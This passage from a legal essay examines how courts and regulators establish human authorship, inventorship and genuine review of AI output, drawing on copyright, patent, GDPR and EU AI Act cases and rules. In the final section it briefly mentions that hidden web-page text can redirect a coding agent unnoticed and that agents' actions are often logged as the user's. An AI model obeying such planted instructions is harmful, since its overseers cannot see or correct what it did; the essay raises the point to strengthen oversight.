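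Under European Union law, a work must reflect its author's personality by expressing free and creative choices. The judge thought a user could make such choices while prompting, and so could be an author, but the choices must shape the output in an objective and clearly identifiable way. In the judge's view, this happens only when the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output so much that the object as a whole counts as the user's own original creation, which the claimant must prove. Picking one result from several is not enough, and neither is giving many open-ended instructions, even if the picture changes with each one.

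The logo of a laptop with a law book floating in front of its screen came from a two-line prompt. The claimant had asked for a "simple but unusual" logo for a website where people can read legal texts. The judge found no creative decision in the prompt. The choice of how to depict the subject had apparently come from the program.

The claimant had put far more work into the logo of an envelope in front of a building with columns, writing and testing a prompt of about 1,700 characters. The judge said that copyright does not reward time or diligence. The claimant also pointed out that he had paid for the premium version of the program, which the judge dismissed as irrelevant.

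Much of the long prompt was too general to indicate what the logo would look like. The claimant asked for a design with "clear evidence of creative interpretation", which in effect told the program to be creative. Other passages left choices to the program, such as whether to show the theme of communication as waves, rays, concentric circles or something else. The claimant specified one colour, a deep navy, by its numerical code, but also invited the program to choose others that would fit. The judge saw no difference between this prompt and a written order to a human designer.

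The third logo, a handshake with a ringing bell, came from a dialogue in which the claimant kept responding to the program's output. He asked for a logo for a job-notification app that would "intermix" a handshake and a bell, chose one of four suggestions, and then requested a series of changes. The judge found that these changes were mostly matters of craft, or else left the artistic decision to the program.

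| Kind of instruction | Example from the claimant's prompts | Why it did not help him |
|---|---|---|
| General wish | "make the bell look more artistic" | The program decides what "artistic" means |
| Correction of an error | "those finger must be white skinned, please" | It puts right an obvious mistake by the program, which is craft |
| Technical touch | "Make the hands a bit more filigree" | It adjusts a feature that the program had already designed |
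| Detailed choice of content | A darker hand in a suit sleeve, a lighter hand without one, "to represent diversity" | The judge called such instructions detailed in part, but saw at most a minor influence on single features |

The judge did not treat anything in this dialogue as a free creative decision. That is easy to accept for the first three rows of the table, but the choice of the hands is harder to dismiss. The claimant decided which hand would be darker and which would wear a suit, and he gave a reason. The contrast was evidently important to the result, since the judge identifies the logo as a handshake between two people of different skin colour. One could answer that a handshake across skin colours is only an idea, and that the program supplied the lines and shading that expressed it, but the judge did not spell this out. "Minor influence" seems a weak description of the feature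 that gives the logo its meaning.

The judge also assessed the instructions mainly by their wording. "More filigree" is vague, but if the hands became finer and the rest of the logo stayed the same, the claimant had more control than the words suggest. The judgment does not discuss any images from before and after his instructions.

Correcting errors may count as mere craft in copyright law, but it is fairly good evidence of control. When the claimant told the program that the fingers had come out in the wrong colour, he showed that he had a definite result in mind, had looked closely enough to notice that the output differed from it, and was prepared to insist on it. A record of this kind of correction would be among the best evidence of control that an AI agent's supervisor could have in her log.

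### Fifteen minutes of Italian brainrot

A dispute in Genoa in November 2026 involved two weak records of the creative process, one doubtful and one thin. A French rights-management company and two creators, one in Indonesia and one in Brazil, asked the city's court to halt sales of trading cards, figures and sticker albums showing "Italian brainrot" characters that the creators said they had made. Italian brainrot is a cast of AI-generated meme creatures with mock-Italian names, including a shark in sneakers and a wooden figure holding a bat.

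The judge refused on 6 November. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), which relies on the news site PPC Land's reading of the order, reports that the key evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session behind the lead character. The session contained six prompts, plus a seventh whose result the user threw away, and lasted about 14 minutes, which the judge rounded to "only 15 minutes". The claimants also submitted an unsigned list of characters and a description of the creative process that they could not prove. The judge accepted that the session might have some value as circumstantial evidence but did not think it pointed to a work of authorship.

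Since a reform in September 2025, Italian copyright has covered human works made with the help of AI tools, provided that they result from the author's intellectual work, according to lecture slides from the University of Palermo (2026). The slides also quote an earlier Italian ruling that using software to generate an image is compatible with authorship but calls for stricter scrutiny of how creative the person was. Judge Wang had said much the same in Beijing.

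Coraggio (2026) argues in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI* that creators must now be able to prove their authorship. Dosi (2026) reports in *Tung Tung Tung Sahur, il tribunale di Genova respinge i creator* that the judge found too little evidence of the two creators' contribution, but also names generic instructions as an obstacle. If the instructions were generic, a signed and dated original of the session would not have changed much, because it would have proved only that someone typed six generic prompts.

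The remark about 15 minutes is less convincing. If long hours do not make someone an author, as the Munich judge held, then a short session should not count against anyone. A photographer may need only a fraction of a second to take a picture. Six prompts could determine the shape, posture and face of a wooden figure, or they could leave all of that to ChatGPT, and only the wording and results of the prompts can show which happened. At most, the short time makes it less likely that the user considered many alternatives.

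The Genoa order is an interim decision. The claimants saved an unfair competition argument for a full trial, where they could also submit any better records they have. A related lawsuit in California is between a French startup that represents several of the characters' creators and the maker of a hit game. It was still open when NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) described it in August.

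### The same log in Beijing and Munich

Li won with a record that would probably have failed in Munich. Many of his terms, such as perfect skin, cinematic and best quality, are general wishes like those the Munich judge set aside. His negative prompt, nearly all of which he had copied, mostly corrects errors in advance, such as badly drawn hands. Lowering the seed by one was not a creative decision. His few definite choices, including the plaits, the light before sunset and the look towards the camera, seem unlikely to dominate a picture whose face, pose and background the program filled in.

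The claimant from Munich would have had a good chance in Beijing with the handshake logo. He had the original prompts, which included several rounds of changes he requested in response to the program's output. The Beijing Internet Court required "a certain amount of intellectual input" and a personal expression, and held that requests reflect more of a person when they are more specific and differ more from other people's. His instructions about the two hands were at least as specific as anything in Li's prompt.

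The courts differ most clearly over comparing an AI model to a commissioned artist. The Munich court counted the comparison against the claimant, because a client who describes what he wants is not the author of what the designer draws. The Beijing judges thought the comparison failed because a human artist has a will of her own and puts her own choices into the picture, while an AI model has no free will and is not a legal person. Since no one else could be the author, they saw a human using a tool.

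On the narrower question of control, the Munich court has the better argument. The absence of a rival author does not show that the user decided what the picture looks like. Dice have no will either, but nobody would say that the player determines the number that comes up. The Beijing court, however, had a different aim, which was to encourage people to create with new tools. A low threshold for copyright serves that aim, even if it sometimes rewards people for decisions that a program made.

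Nobody yet knows what would meet the Munich threshold. The judge described in some detail what falls short but had no example of a prompt that succeeds, and the local court's ruling does not bind other German courts. The threshold in principle leaves more room for prompting than the US Copyright Office, which holds that prompts alone do not currently give a user enough control, but a claimant with only prompts would be unwise to count on winning under either.

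Even before Li's case, Chinese courts had accepted human choices fairly removed from the final output. Zhang and Li describe a 2019 lawsuit over a stock-market report that Tencent employees had produced with a program called Dreamwriter. The article ended with a note that Dreamwriter had written it automatically. Stephen Thaler's application in the United States had failed because of a similar description, but Tencent won 1,500 yuan. The employees had selected the types of data, the conditions that would trigger an article, the templates and the stock of phrases. The court counted these choices as creative even though the employees made them some time before the program generated the text.

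## How does patent law prove that a person, not a tool, had the idea?

US patent law gives even more weight than the Dreamwriter court did to what a person had in mind before the result existed. It treats the people who conceived an invention as its inventors, even if others built and tested it. In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, defined conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

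The idea must be more definite than a goal such as "a drug that treats AIDS." Giving a particular compound, in a particular dose, to people infected with HIV is definite enough. Conception is complete once someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry out the idea without extensive research. The inventor doesn't have to know that it will work.

Nobody can observe this mental act, so US courts have long had rules for proving it. Many of these rules date from when the United States gave a patent to whoever invented first, and rivals disputed the dates. The first inventor to file now generally wins, but courts still have to decide who conceived an invention, because naming the wrong people can make a patent invalid.

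### Why courts want more than the inventor's word

*Price v. Symsek*, decided by the Federal Circuit in 1993, was a dispute about waste heat from furnaces. Two U.S. Steel engineers, Dale Symsek and Nancy Regelin, had patented a system with a large tank of hot fluid between two heat exchangers, which evened out swings in temperature. Richard Price, who had worked with their division, said he had thought of it first and they had got it from him.

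The court would not accept Price's testimony by itself. It quoted a warning from an 1897 decision that such easy proof would offer "great temptation to perjury" and leave the other side almost no way to answer. Even honest inventors can convince themselves over the years that they conceived a valuable invention. Price therefore needed corroboration, meaning evidence for his account that did not come from him alone.

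Price had a drawing dated 20 March 1982, more than ten months before the date the patent office's board had accepted for Symsek's idea. The secretary of Price's company swore that she had seen the drawing around that day and that the company routinely kept such drawings. The board dismissed her evidence, partly because she had not shown that she understood the drawing. The Federal Circuit held that she didn't need to. The board could read the drawing itself, and her evidence mattered because it supported the date.

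The court applied the "rule of reason", under which a tribunal weighs all the evidence together to decide whether the inventor's story is credible. No single item has to prove the case. In a footnote, the court listed eight factors:

- the delay between the event and the trial
- any interest the witnesses have in the outcome
- contradiction or impeachment of the testimony
- corroboration
- how well the witnesses knew the details of the invention
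- how improbable the claimed earlier use was, given the state of the field
- the invention's impact on its industry
- the relationship between the witness and the person claiming the earlier use

The secretary worked for Price's company and shared his surname, which could count against her, but the board had not doubted her honesty. The board had demanded proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal trials. The Federal Circuit sent the case back and told the board to ask instead whether Price's account was highly probable.

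Documents can be enough to support an inventor's testimony without another helpful witness. IPWatchdog (2017) describes a later case in which a company's papers adequately supported the testimony of an inventor named Charrat.

Laboratories turned these rules into a routine. A researcher writes in a bound notebook, whose numbered pages make it hard to insert an entry later, and signs and dates each entry. A colleague then reads the page and signs it too, often under the words "read and understood". The colleague should know enough to follow the work but should not be a possible co-inventor, who would have the same interest in having the account believed. Without the colleague's signature, the notebook is only the inventor's own account, though an early one.

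### Compound S

Burroughs Wellcome, a drug company, won most of its case with a patent application it had drafted before an outside laboratory reported its test results. In October 1984, one of the company's scientists chose a known compound, AZT, for tests against two mouse viruses. AZT worked well, and in December the company's team met to discuss patenting it as a treatment for AIDS. On 4 February 1985 the company sent a sample, labelled only "Compound S", to Samuel Broder at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose laboratory could test it against live HIV in human cells. By 6 February the company had drafted an application that described the compound, the doses and the use against HIV. Broder telephoned on 20 February to say that Compound S was active.

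Two generic drug makers, Barr and Novopharm, argued that Broder and his colleague Hiroaka Mitsuya were co-inventors because nobody had good reason to believe AZT would work against HIV until the two scientists tested it. Barr had a licence from the government, which Barr said owned the NIH scientists' share of the patents.

The Federal Circuit rejected this argument for five of the six patents. It said that conception had happened in the inventors' minds, and that the draft only corroborated their claim to have had the complete idea before Broder's call. The NIH scientists had used considerable skill, and the company had hardly controlled their tests, but they had confirmed an idea the inventors already had. The court also looked at what happened next, because a long series of failures and changes would have suggested that the company's idea was not yet settled.

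The sixth patent covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The draft did not mention this effect. The plan for the first patient study did include monitoring T-cells, but NIH scientists might have helped write it, so it was weaker evidence of what the company's own inventors had thought. The court sent this patent back for further proceedings. A chat transcript has the same weakness as the study plan, because the model wrote much of it and an idea in it is not necessarily the user's.

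Judge Lourie, dissenting in part, objected to the majority's view that a successful experiment can corroborate an earlier idea. He thought corroboration had to be independent of the inventor and show when the inventor had the idea, whereas success shows only that the idea works. His objection matters more when the idea may have come from an AI model, because a compound works equally well whether the chemist or the model thought of it.

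If an AI system had tested Compound S in place of Broder's laboratory, the outcome should have been the same, because the inventors had already recorded what to use and how. The case is much harder if the AI system proposes the compound. Conceiving a chemical compound requires knowing both its structure and a way to make it, and a chemist who asks a model for "something that blocks this enzyme" knows neither. If a human colleague had given her the answer, he would be an inventor. But US law doesn't allow a model to be an inventor, so either the chemist conceived the compound when she read the output, or nobody did.

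### From "significant contribution" to "tool"

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has given two answers in less than two years. The first, *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024), required a human to have made a "significant contribution" to each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers). The USPTO took its test for this from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about disputes between human co-inventors. The person must contribute significantly to the conception or first working version of the invention, make a contribution of some quality relative to the whole invention, and do more than explain what is already well known.

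The USPTO added that giving an AI system a problem might not make someone an inventor, though designing a prompt to get a particular solution could. Recognising a good output was not necessarily enough, especially if anyone with ordinary skill in the field would see its value. A person could qualify by making a significant change to the output or, in some situations, by running a successful experiment with it. Owning or overseeing the AI system did not by itself make someone an inventor.

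In November 2025, under a new director, the USPTO withdrew all of this. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment and research databases, even when they supply ideas. It limits the *Pannu* test to disputes among humans. When one person works with an AI system, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense.

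The new test is stricter on paper for someone working alone, but it will probably be easier to meet. She must have had every element of the claimed invention in mind, whereas in 2024 a significant contribution to each claim was enough. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administration rather than a change in the law, and say that the USPTO is encouraging examiners to be more favourable to granting patents. The revised guidance also drops the warning about merely recognising a good output. It leaves unclear whether reading a finished solution on a screen counts as forming the idea in one's own mind, which is the main difficulty when a model proposes a compound.

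Neither version of the guidance requires applicants to file prompts, notebooks or other process records. In 2024 the USPTO said that applicants would "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship", but that they must disclose evidence that an AI system made a contribution credited to a named inventor. It also said examiners could ask for information if they had reason to doubt a claim. These duties and powers come from older regulations, so they still apply even though the 2024 guidance has been withdrawn. Akopyan (2026) argues in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* that an exchange with an AI system can create a duty to disclose because of the information it gives the applicant. Otherwise, the USPTO generally presumes that applicants have named the right inventors. As with copyright registration, an opponent in court is more likely than the agency to ask hard questions.

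A 2026 decision made errors in naming inventors more serious, although it didn't involve AI. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a maker of cable railings admitted that it had left two co-inventors off its patents. It found one but couldn't notify the other, who had left his job years earlier without a forwarding address. The law therefore did not allow a correction, and in April the Federal Circuit held the patents invalid. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) concludes that if a lawsuit revealed that an AI system had conceived the whole invention, there would apparently be no one to add and no way to save the patent.

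IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) points out that thin records can also protect a patent owner, because a challenger must prove the error by clear and convincing evidence. Neither commentary cites a court decision that applies the 2025 guidance. The guidance is written for examiners, and a court could read the statute differently.

### Two hundred candidates

Suppose a chemist is looking for a compound that blocks an enzyme involved in gout. On Tuesday she prompts a model, which returns 200 structures, and she picks number 137. The following week she makes the compound and it works. Her notebook might contain any of these entries. Each is signed on the day it is written by a chemist from another project who has no stake in the patent, except the last, which is signed by the technician who ran the test.

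| Entry | When she made it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Find a compound that blocks the enzyme" | Monday, before the prompt | Only that she had a goal |
| A drawing of a complete structure and a way to make it | Monday, before the prompt | Conception, if number 137 is the compound she drew |
| "137 has the best predicted score" | Tuesday, after the output | Only that she recognised a promising result |
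| Her reasons for rejecting the other 199 | Tuesday, after the output | That she understood the choice |
| 137 with a fluorine atom added at a stated position to slow its breakdown in the liver, and a way to make it | Wednesday, before any test | Conception of the altered compound |
| "137 blocks the enzyme" | The following week | That the compound works |

IPWatchdog puts more weight on the reasons for rejection. It argues that an engineer who can explain why one candidate works and the others don't has in substance described the invention as precisely as the law requires. That seems too generous. In the AZT case, the Federal Circuit called an inventor's reasons for choosing an approach irrelevant to conception. A good critic can also explain the merits of a compound that someone else designed.

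The rejected candidates are worth keeping for another reason. If the version with fluorine is not among the 200, the chemist can show that it did not come from that run, but if it is number 61, her Wednesday entry loses most of its value as evidence. The saved output should therefore include the complete list and the prompt, ideally in a copy that she can't edit.

If she patents number 137 unchanged, her case is weak unless she drew it on Monday or contributed something else. For example, if the model supplied only a structure that no routine method could produce, and she worked out how to make it, she would have supplied a necessary part of the conception. A dated page describing her method would be good evidence of that. Under the 2025 guidance, an examiner would probably never ask for that page, but a competitor might.

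### What an agent's supervisor could borrow

An AI agent's supervisor could make a record similar to the chemist's Monday drawing. Before the agent starts handling refunds, she could write down that it may repay customers only for damaged goods and must stop and ask her after ten refunds in a day. She could send the note to a colleague in another department, who could later confirm when it arrived without understanding the software, much as Price's secretary did for his drawing. If the log then shows the agent stopping at ten, it is reasonable to credit her instruction. A week of correct refunds without such a note would be poor evidence of her control, for the reason Judge Lourie gave about successful experiments.

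An inventor's work can be finished before anyone tests the idea. Burroughs Wellcome got the benefit of Broder's experiments even though it hardly controlled them and could not be sure that AZT would work. A supervisor who wrote excellent instructions and then ignored the agent for a month would have done what patent law requires of an inventor, but she would not have overseen the agent, because to do that she has to know what it is doing while she can still stop it. Countersigning can't prove that she knew, because a colleague can't witness her attention to dozens of actions an hour as easily as a page of instructions.

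## How do courts and regulators tell real human review from a token one?

When a company uses software to refuse loans, reject job applicants or close drivers' accounts, courts and regulators have to judge how attentively a person reviewed the software's proposed decision. The dispute is over whether that person made a decision of their own, not over who wrote or thought of something.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, in principle, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. There are exceptions, for example if the person consents or a contract makes the automation necessary (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). A company that relies on one of these exceptions must still let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision. The person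 can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

If any human click counted as review, a company could easily avoid these duties. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities therefore treat a decision as fully automated if employees rubber-stamp it. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

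The United Kingdom applies much the same test. Under the Information Commissioner's Office's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. The consequences are milder than in the EU because a 2025 Act lets British organisations automate most decisions. They must still tell people about the decisions, hear their objections, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

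The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles. A company that says a person made a decision should therefore expect to have to prove it.

### Uber's risk team

Four Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They wanted to know how its software had judged them, and their right to an explanation depended on whether the decisions were fully automated. Uber said that the software only flagged possible fraud and that its Operational Risk team decided what to do. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

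The Amsterdam District Court accepted this description in March 2021. It did not have to examine what the two employees actually did, because the drivers had not contested the description and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven. At the time, Gellert and colleagues thought the case was clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for fraud, and that internal protocols required the two employees to analyse other facts as well before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. Uber said its risk team in Kraków investigated each flagged case by hand.

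The court found nothing to show that this work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The two summaries of the judgment identify several gaps in Uber's evidence:

- an explanation of how the employees had influenced the decisions
- any sign that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side
- examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to close the account

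Figures for accounts the team had reopened would have been better still, because they would have shown that a flag from the software did not decide the outcome. Details of the employees' qualifications would also have helped Uber, because the guidelines require a competent reviewer.

Jacob Turner, a barrister at Fountain Court Chambers, notes that the ruling overturned the first court's decision on human review. Uber therefore had to give the three drivers an explanation. It had argued that the workings of its fraud detection were trade secrets, but the court considered it disproportionate to withhold everything.

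The fourth driver lost. Uber said that someone had interviewed him before closing the account, and nobody disputed it. The drivers hadn't disputed Uber's description of its risk team in 2021 either, but the lack of dispute is stronger evidence here, because a driver knows whether anyone interviewed him but can't know what happened at a desk in Kraków. Even so, the interview shows only that his side could have reached a human before Uber closed the account. Notes of what he said and what the employee then checked would help show whether the interview made any difference.

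The District Court had accepted a description of the procedure as proof of what happened to the four drivers. The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that employees had followed the procedure and that their work could change the result.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other deactivations, which took place between 2018 and 2022. It worked with the French regulator, CNIL, which had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings.

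Uber has appealed. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also says few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021.

Good logs could settle much of the dispute about permanent deactivations. For each of the 126 drivers, Uber would need an entry that names an employee, gives her reasons and was written before the account closed. The fraud suspensions are harder to defend with records, because a driver stops earning as soon as the software suspends him. An employee may review the case thoroughly the next day, but she can only reverse a decision that has already taken effect.

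### When a score is the decision

It can also be unclear which step in a process is the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused her a loan, one applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

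The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was concerned that applicants would otherwise be unable to get their score explained, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the credit agency, having officially made no decision, would not have to.

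A loan officer's formal authority therefore counts for less than it once seemed to. In 2021, Gellert and colleagues suggested that Article 22 arguably did not apply when a bank employee refused a loan on an AI system's recommendation. After *SCHUFA*, whether it applies depends on how heavily the employee relied on that recommendation. Suppose 200 people with low scores apply for loans. If the bank lends to 60 of them after looking at their payslips, its staff are evidently treating the score as one fact among several. If it lends to none, the score probably decided the outcome, even if an employee signed every refusal. An approval record for each case would look the same under both practices.

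A company may also need evidence that its customers hold. Whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on what banks do with its scores, and the banks have the loan files. Similarly, a company that sells software for screening job applicants can tell its customers to review every result, but it would need their records to know whether they do.

### What regulators want to see

In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority began consulting on what makes a review meaningful. Its draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew partly on its own staff's experience and quoted a complaint that court precedents were scarce. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when a case warrants it. The final version,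 released in July 2025, requires them to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

This is good advice, but Uber already instructed employees in its protocols to look beyond the software's report. A company can copy the guidance into a manual without following it. A case file would be evidence of real review if the reviewer mentioned something missing from the software's data, such as a road closure that explains a driver's detour.

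The UK's ICO published its draft guidance on automated decision-making on 31 March 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's summary, says the ICO expects a trained person to review every decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant factors and have the power to change the outcome. The ICO also expects organisations to keep records of these reviews. Spot checks are not enough, as Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* also points out. Checking one refused application in twenty may help a manager assess how well the software works, but it leaves the other nineteen without human review.

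Being involved in a decision is therefore different from overseeing a system. Suppose a supervisor sets sensible limits for an AI agent that rejects job applicants, samples its work every day and stops it when something goes wrong. She may well be overseeing it effectively, and may even satisfy the EU AI Act's separate human oversight duty, but most of the rejections are still solely automated.

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that a system falls outside the requirements if it merely applies rules already set by a human, such as which types of payment card to accept. That is sensible for payment cards, but Uber's fraud software also applied rules, and presumably people wrote them. The exception would remove most of the protection unless the ICO limits it to rules that require no judgement about the person.

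How often reviewers agree with the software also matters. In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). But a conscientious reviewer may agree with an accurate system nearly every time. A low override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change) is therefore a reason to look for other evidence of review, but doesn't settle whether the review was real. The ICO also wanted reviewers to feel confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. Bonus rules and performance targets might show whether they had that confidence, though a log can't.

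Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to about 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, though the sample is too small to give a national rate. The mistake is easy to make. If software ranks 400 applications and a recruiter carefully reads only the top 20, she will think of the ranking as help with her decision. Her notes will show that she reviewed those 20 carefully, even though the software alone rejected the other 380 applicants.

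The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and no final version of the guidance was known by early December. The EU rule may change too. PPC Land describes a European Commission proposal from November 2025 that would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, and would state that they may do so even if a human could have made the decision. Companies would then have less reason to prove that a human was involved, because they could lawfully make more decisions without one.

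### 1.2 seconds per claim

In the United States, review time has become evidence in a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code and picks out claims that don't meet its coverage policies. A doctor employed by Cigna then signs off the denial. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on the system, and customers sued in California. They say the doctors denied claims in batches and spent an average of 1.2 seconds "reviewing" each one. Both sides set out their positions in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025).

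At that speed, a doctor would get through 3,000 claims an hour. Cigna calls the figure inaccurate and says it would not support the plaintiffs' claims anyway. The company says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical literature. It adds that its doctors would overturn a denial on appeal if shown that the treatment was necessary.

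This reply has some merit, because a doctor whose only task is to check whether a code appears on a list may need very little time. But then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing to what the software has done, and the plaintiffs argue that California law requires licensed physicians, "not computers", to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The parties therefore disagree about what the doctors had to review as well as how long they took, and timing the reviews can't settle the first question.

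An average also doesn't show how the time was spent. A doctor who averages 1.2 seconds per claim might think for a minute and then release fifty denials with one click, open fifty claims in turn and glance at each, or study one odd claim for most of the minute and sign off on the rest with barely a look. To tell these apart, the court would need to know when each claim was open and what information the doctor could see.

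In March 2025 the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim, for the benefits themselves, because they could not point to anything in their health plans that required Cigna to cover the treatments or prohibited a system like PxDx. The judge allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members of the plans and had violated California's unfair competition law. Three plaintiffs remained until August 2026, when the parties agreed to dismiss one of them in *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Of the two remaining plaintiffs, only Samantha Dababneh is left to pursue the claim under state law.

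By late August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to seek to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way, and to allow further briefs until March 2027. The court had not yet ruled on whether the doctors' reviews were genuine.

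### Records that would answer the question

To prove its reviews were real, a company needs records of what the reviewers did in individual cases, but much of the documentation it can most easily produce describes what they were supposed to do.

| Fact in question | Record that would help to show it | Weaker record that a company might offer |
|---|---|---|
| The review came before the decision took effect | Times of the software's flag, the reviewer's decision and the suspension or refusal | An approval record that doesn't say when the effect began |
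| The reviewer could change the outcome | Her system permissions, and cases in which her change took effect | A job description that gives her authority |
| She was competent to judge | Her training, and her results on practice cases | A list of people who attended a course |
| She considered the relevant facts | The documents she opened, and notes on facts missing from the software's report | Reasons copied from the software's report |
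| The affected person had a say | Notes of an interview before the decision, and of what the reviewer checked afterwards | A letter explaining how to appeal |
| Someone reviewed every case | A reviewer's entry for each decision, including each rejection | A report on spot checks |
| She had enough time | How long each case was open, and how many she handled in a shift | An average for a whole batch |
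| The review could affect the result | Examples and figures for cases that reviewers decided differently from the software | A protocol that allows them to disagree |

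## What would an AI agent's log have to contain?

The supervisor of an AI agent often sees only the results of its work, such as a changed program, a payment or a sent email. Ordinary records describe these results accurately but leave out most of what anyone would need to judge who controlled them.

Programmers save each change to a program as a commit, which records the altered lines, the time and the account that made the change. If an agent wrote the change, the commit doesn't show what instruction it had, which model it ran or whether anyone checked the work. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that the usual safeguards assume an author whom colleagues can question later, whereas an agent's session ends with the job. Text hidden in a web page could also have given the agent a new instruction, and the altered lines wouldn't show it. Sundar Pichai, Google's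 chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code and that engineers approved it, but commits alone can't show what that approval involved.

Running the agent again would not replace records missing from the log, because the agent may take different steps when given the same request, and the files and web pages it reads may have changed. Li could regenerate his picture for the Beijing court because he had the seed and the settings.

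It can be unclear whether a person or an agent made a payment or sent an email. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. If an agent uses its owner's login to pay an invoice, the records show that she paid it. She could then claim credit or be blamed for a decision she never made.

### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. Under *Article 12*, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider (the company that developed the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor how the system works.

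These purposes concern the system rather than its supervisors. Article 12 explicitly requires logs to identify people only when the system performs remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show who verified the results. An AI recruitment agent's log could apparently satisfy Article 12 without mentioning a human.

Human oversight is a separate duty. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't mention logs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output, override that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar means. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,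 authority and support.

A system can therefore meet the logging duty without meeting the oversight duty. For example, an AI recruitment agent might record every CV it reads and every score it gives, while nobody at the employer knows how to stop it. Conversely, a recruiter could closely watch and often overrule a system that records nothing, but she would struggle to prove that she had overseen it.

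Providers, under Article 19, and deployers, under Article 26, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short compared with how long disputes take. The Dutch fine against Uber came roughly four years after the last of the deactivations it concerned, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would have had none from those deactivations.

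None of these duties applies yet because a recent amendment postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety rules. Even then, many agents will fall outside them. Kainan and Hershman note that the duties govern a high-risk system in operation, and don't automatically govern a tool used to develop another product. For that reason, the duties often won't cover a coding agent.

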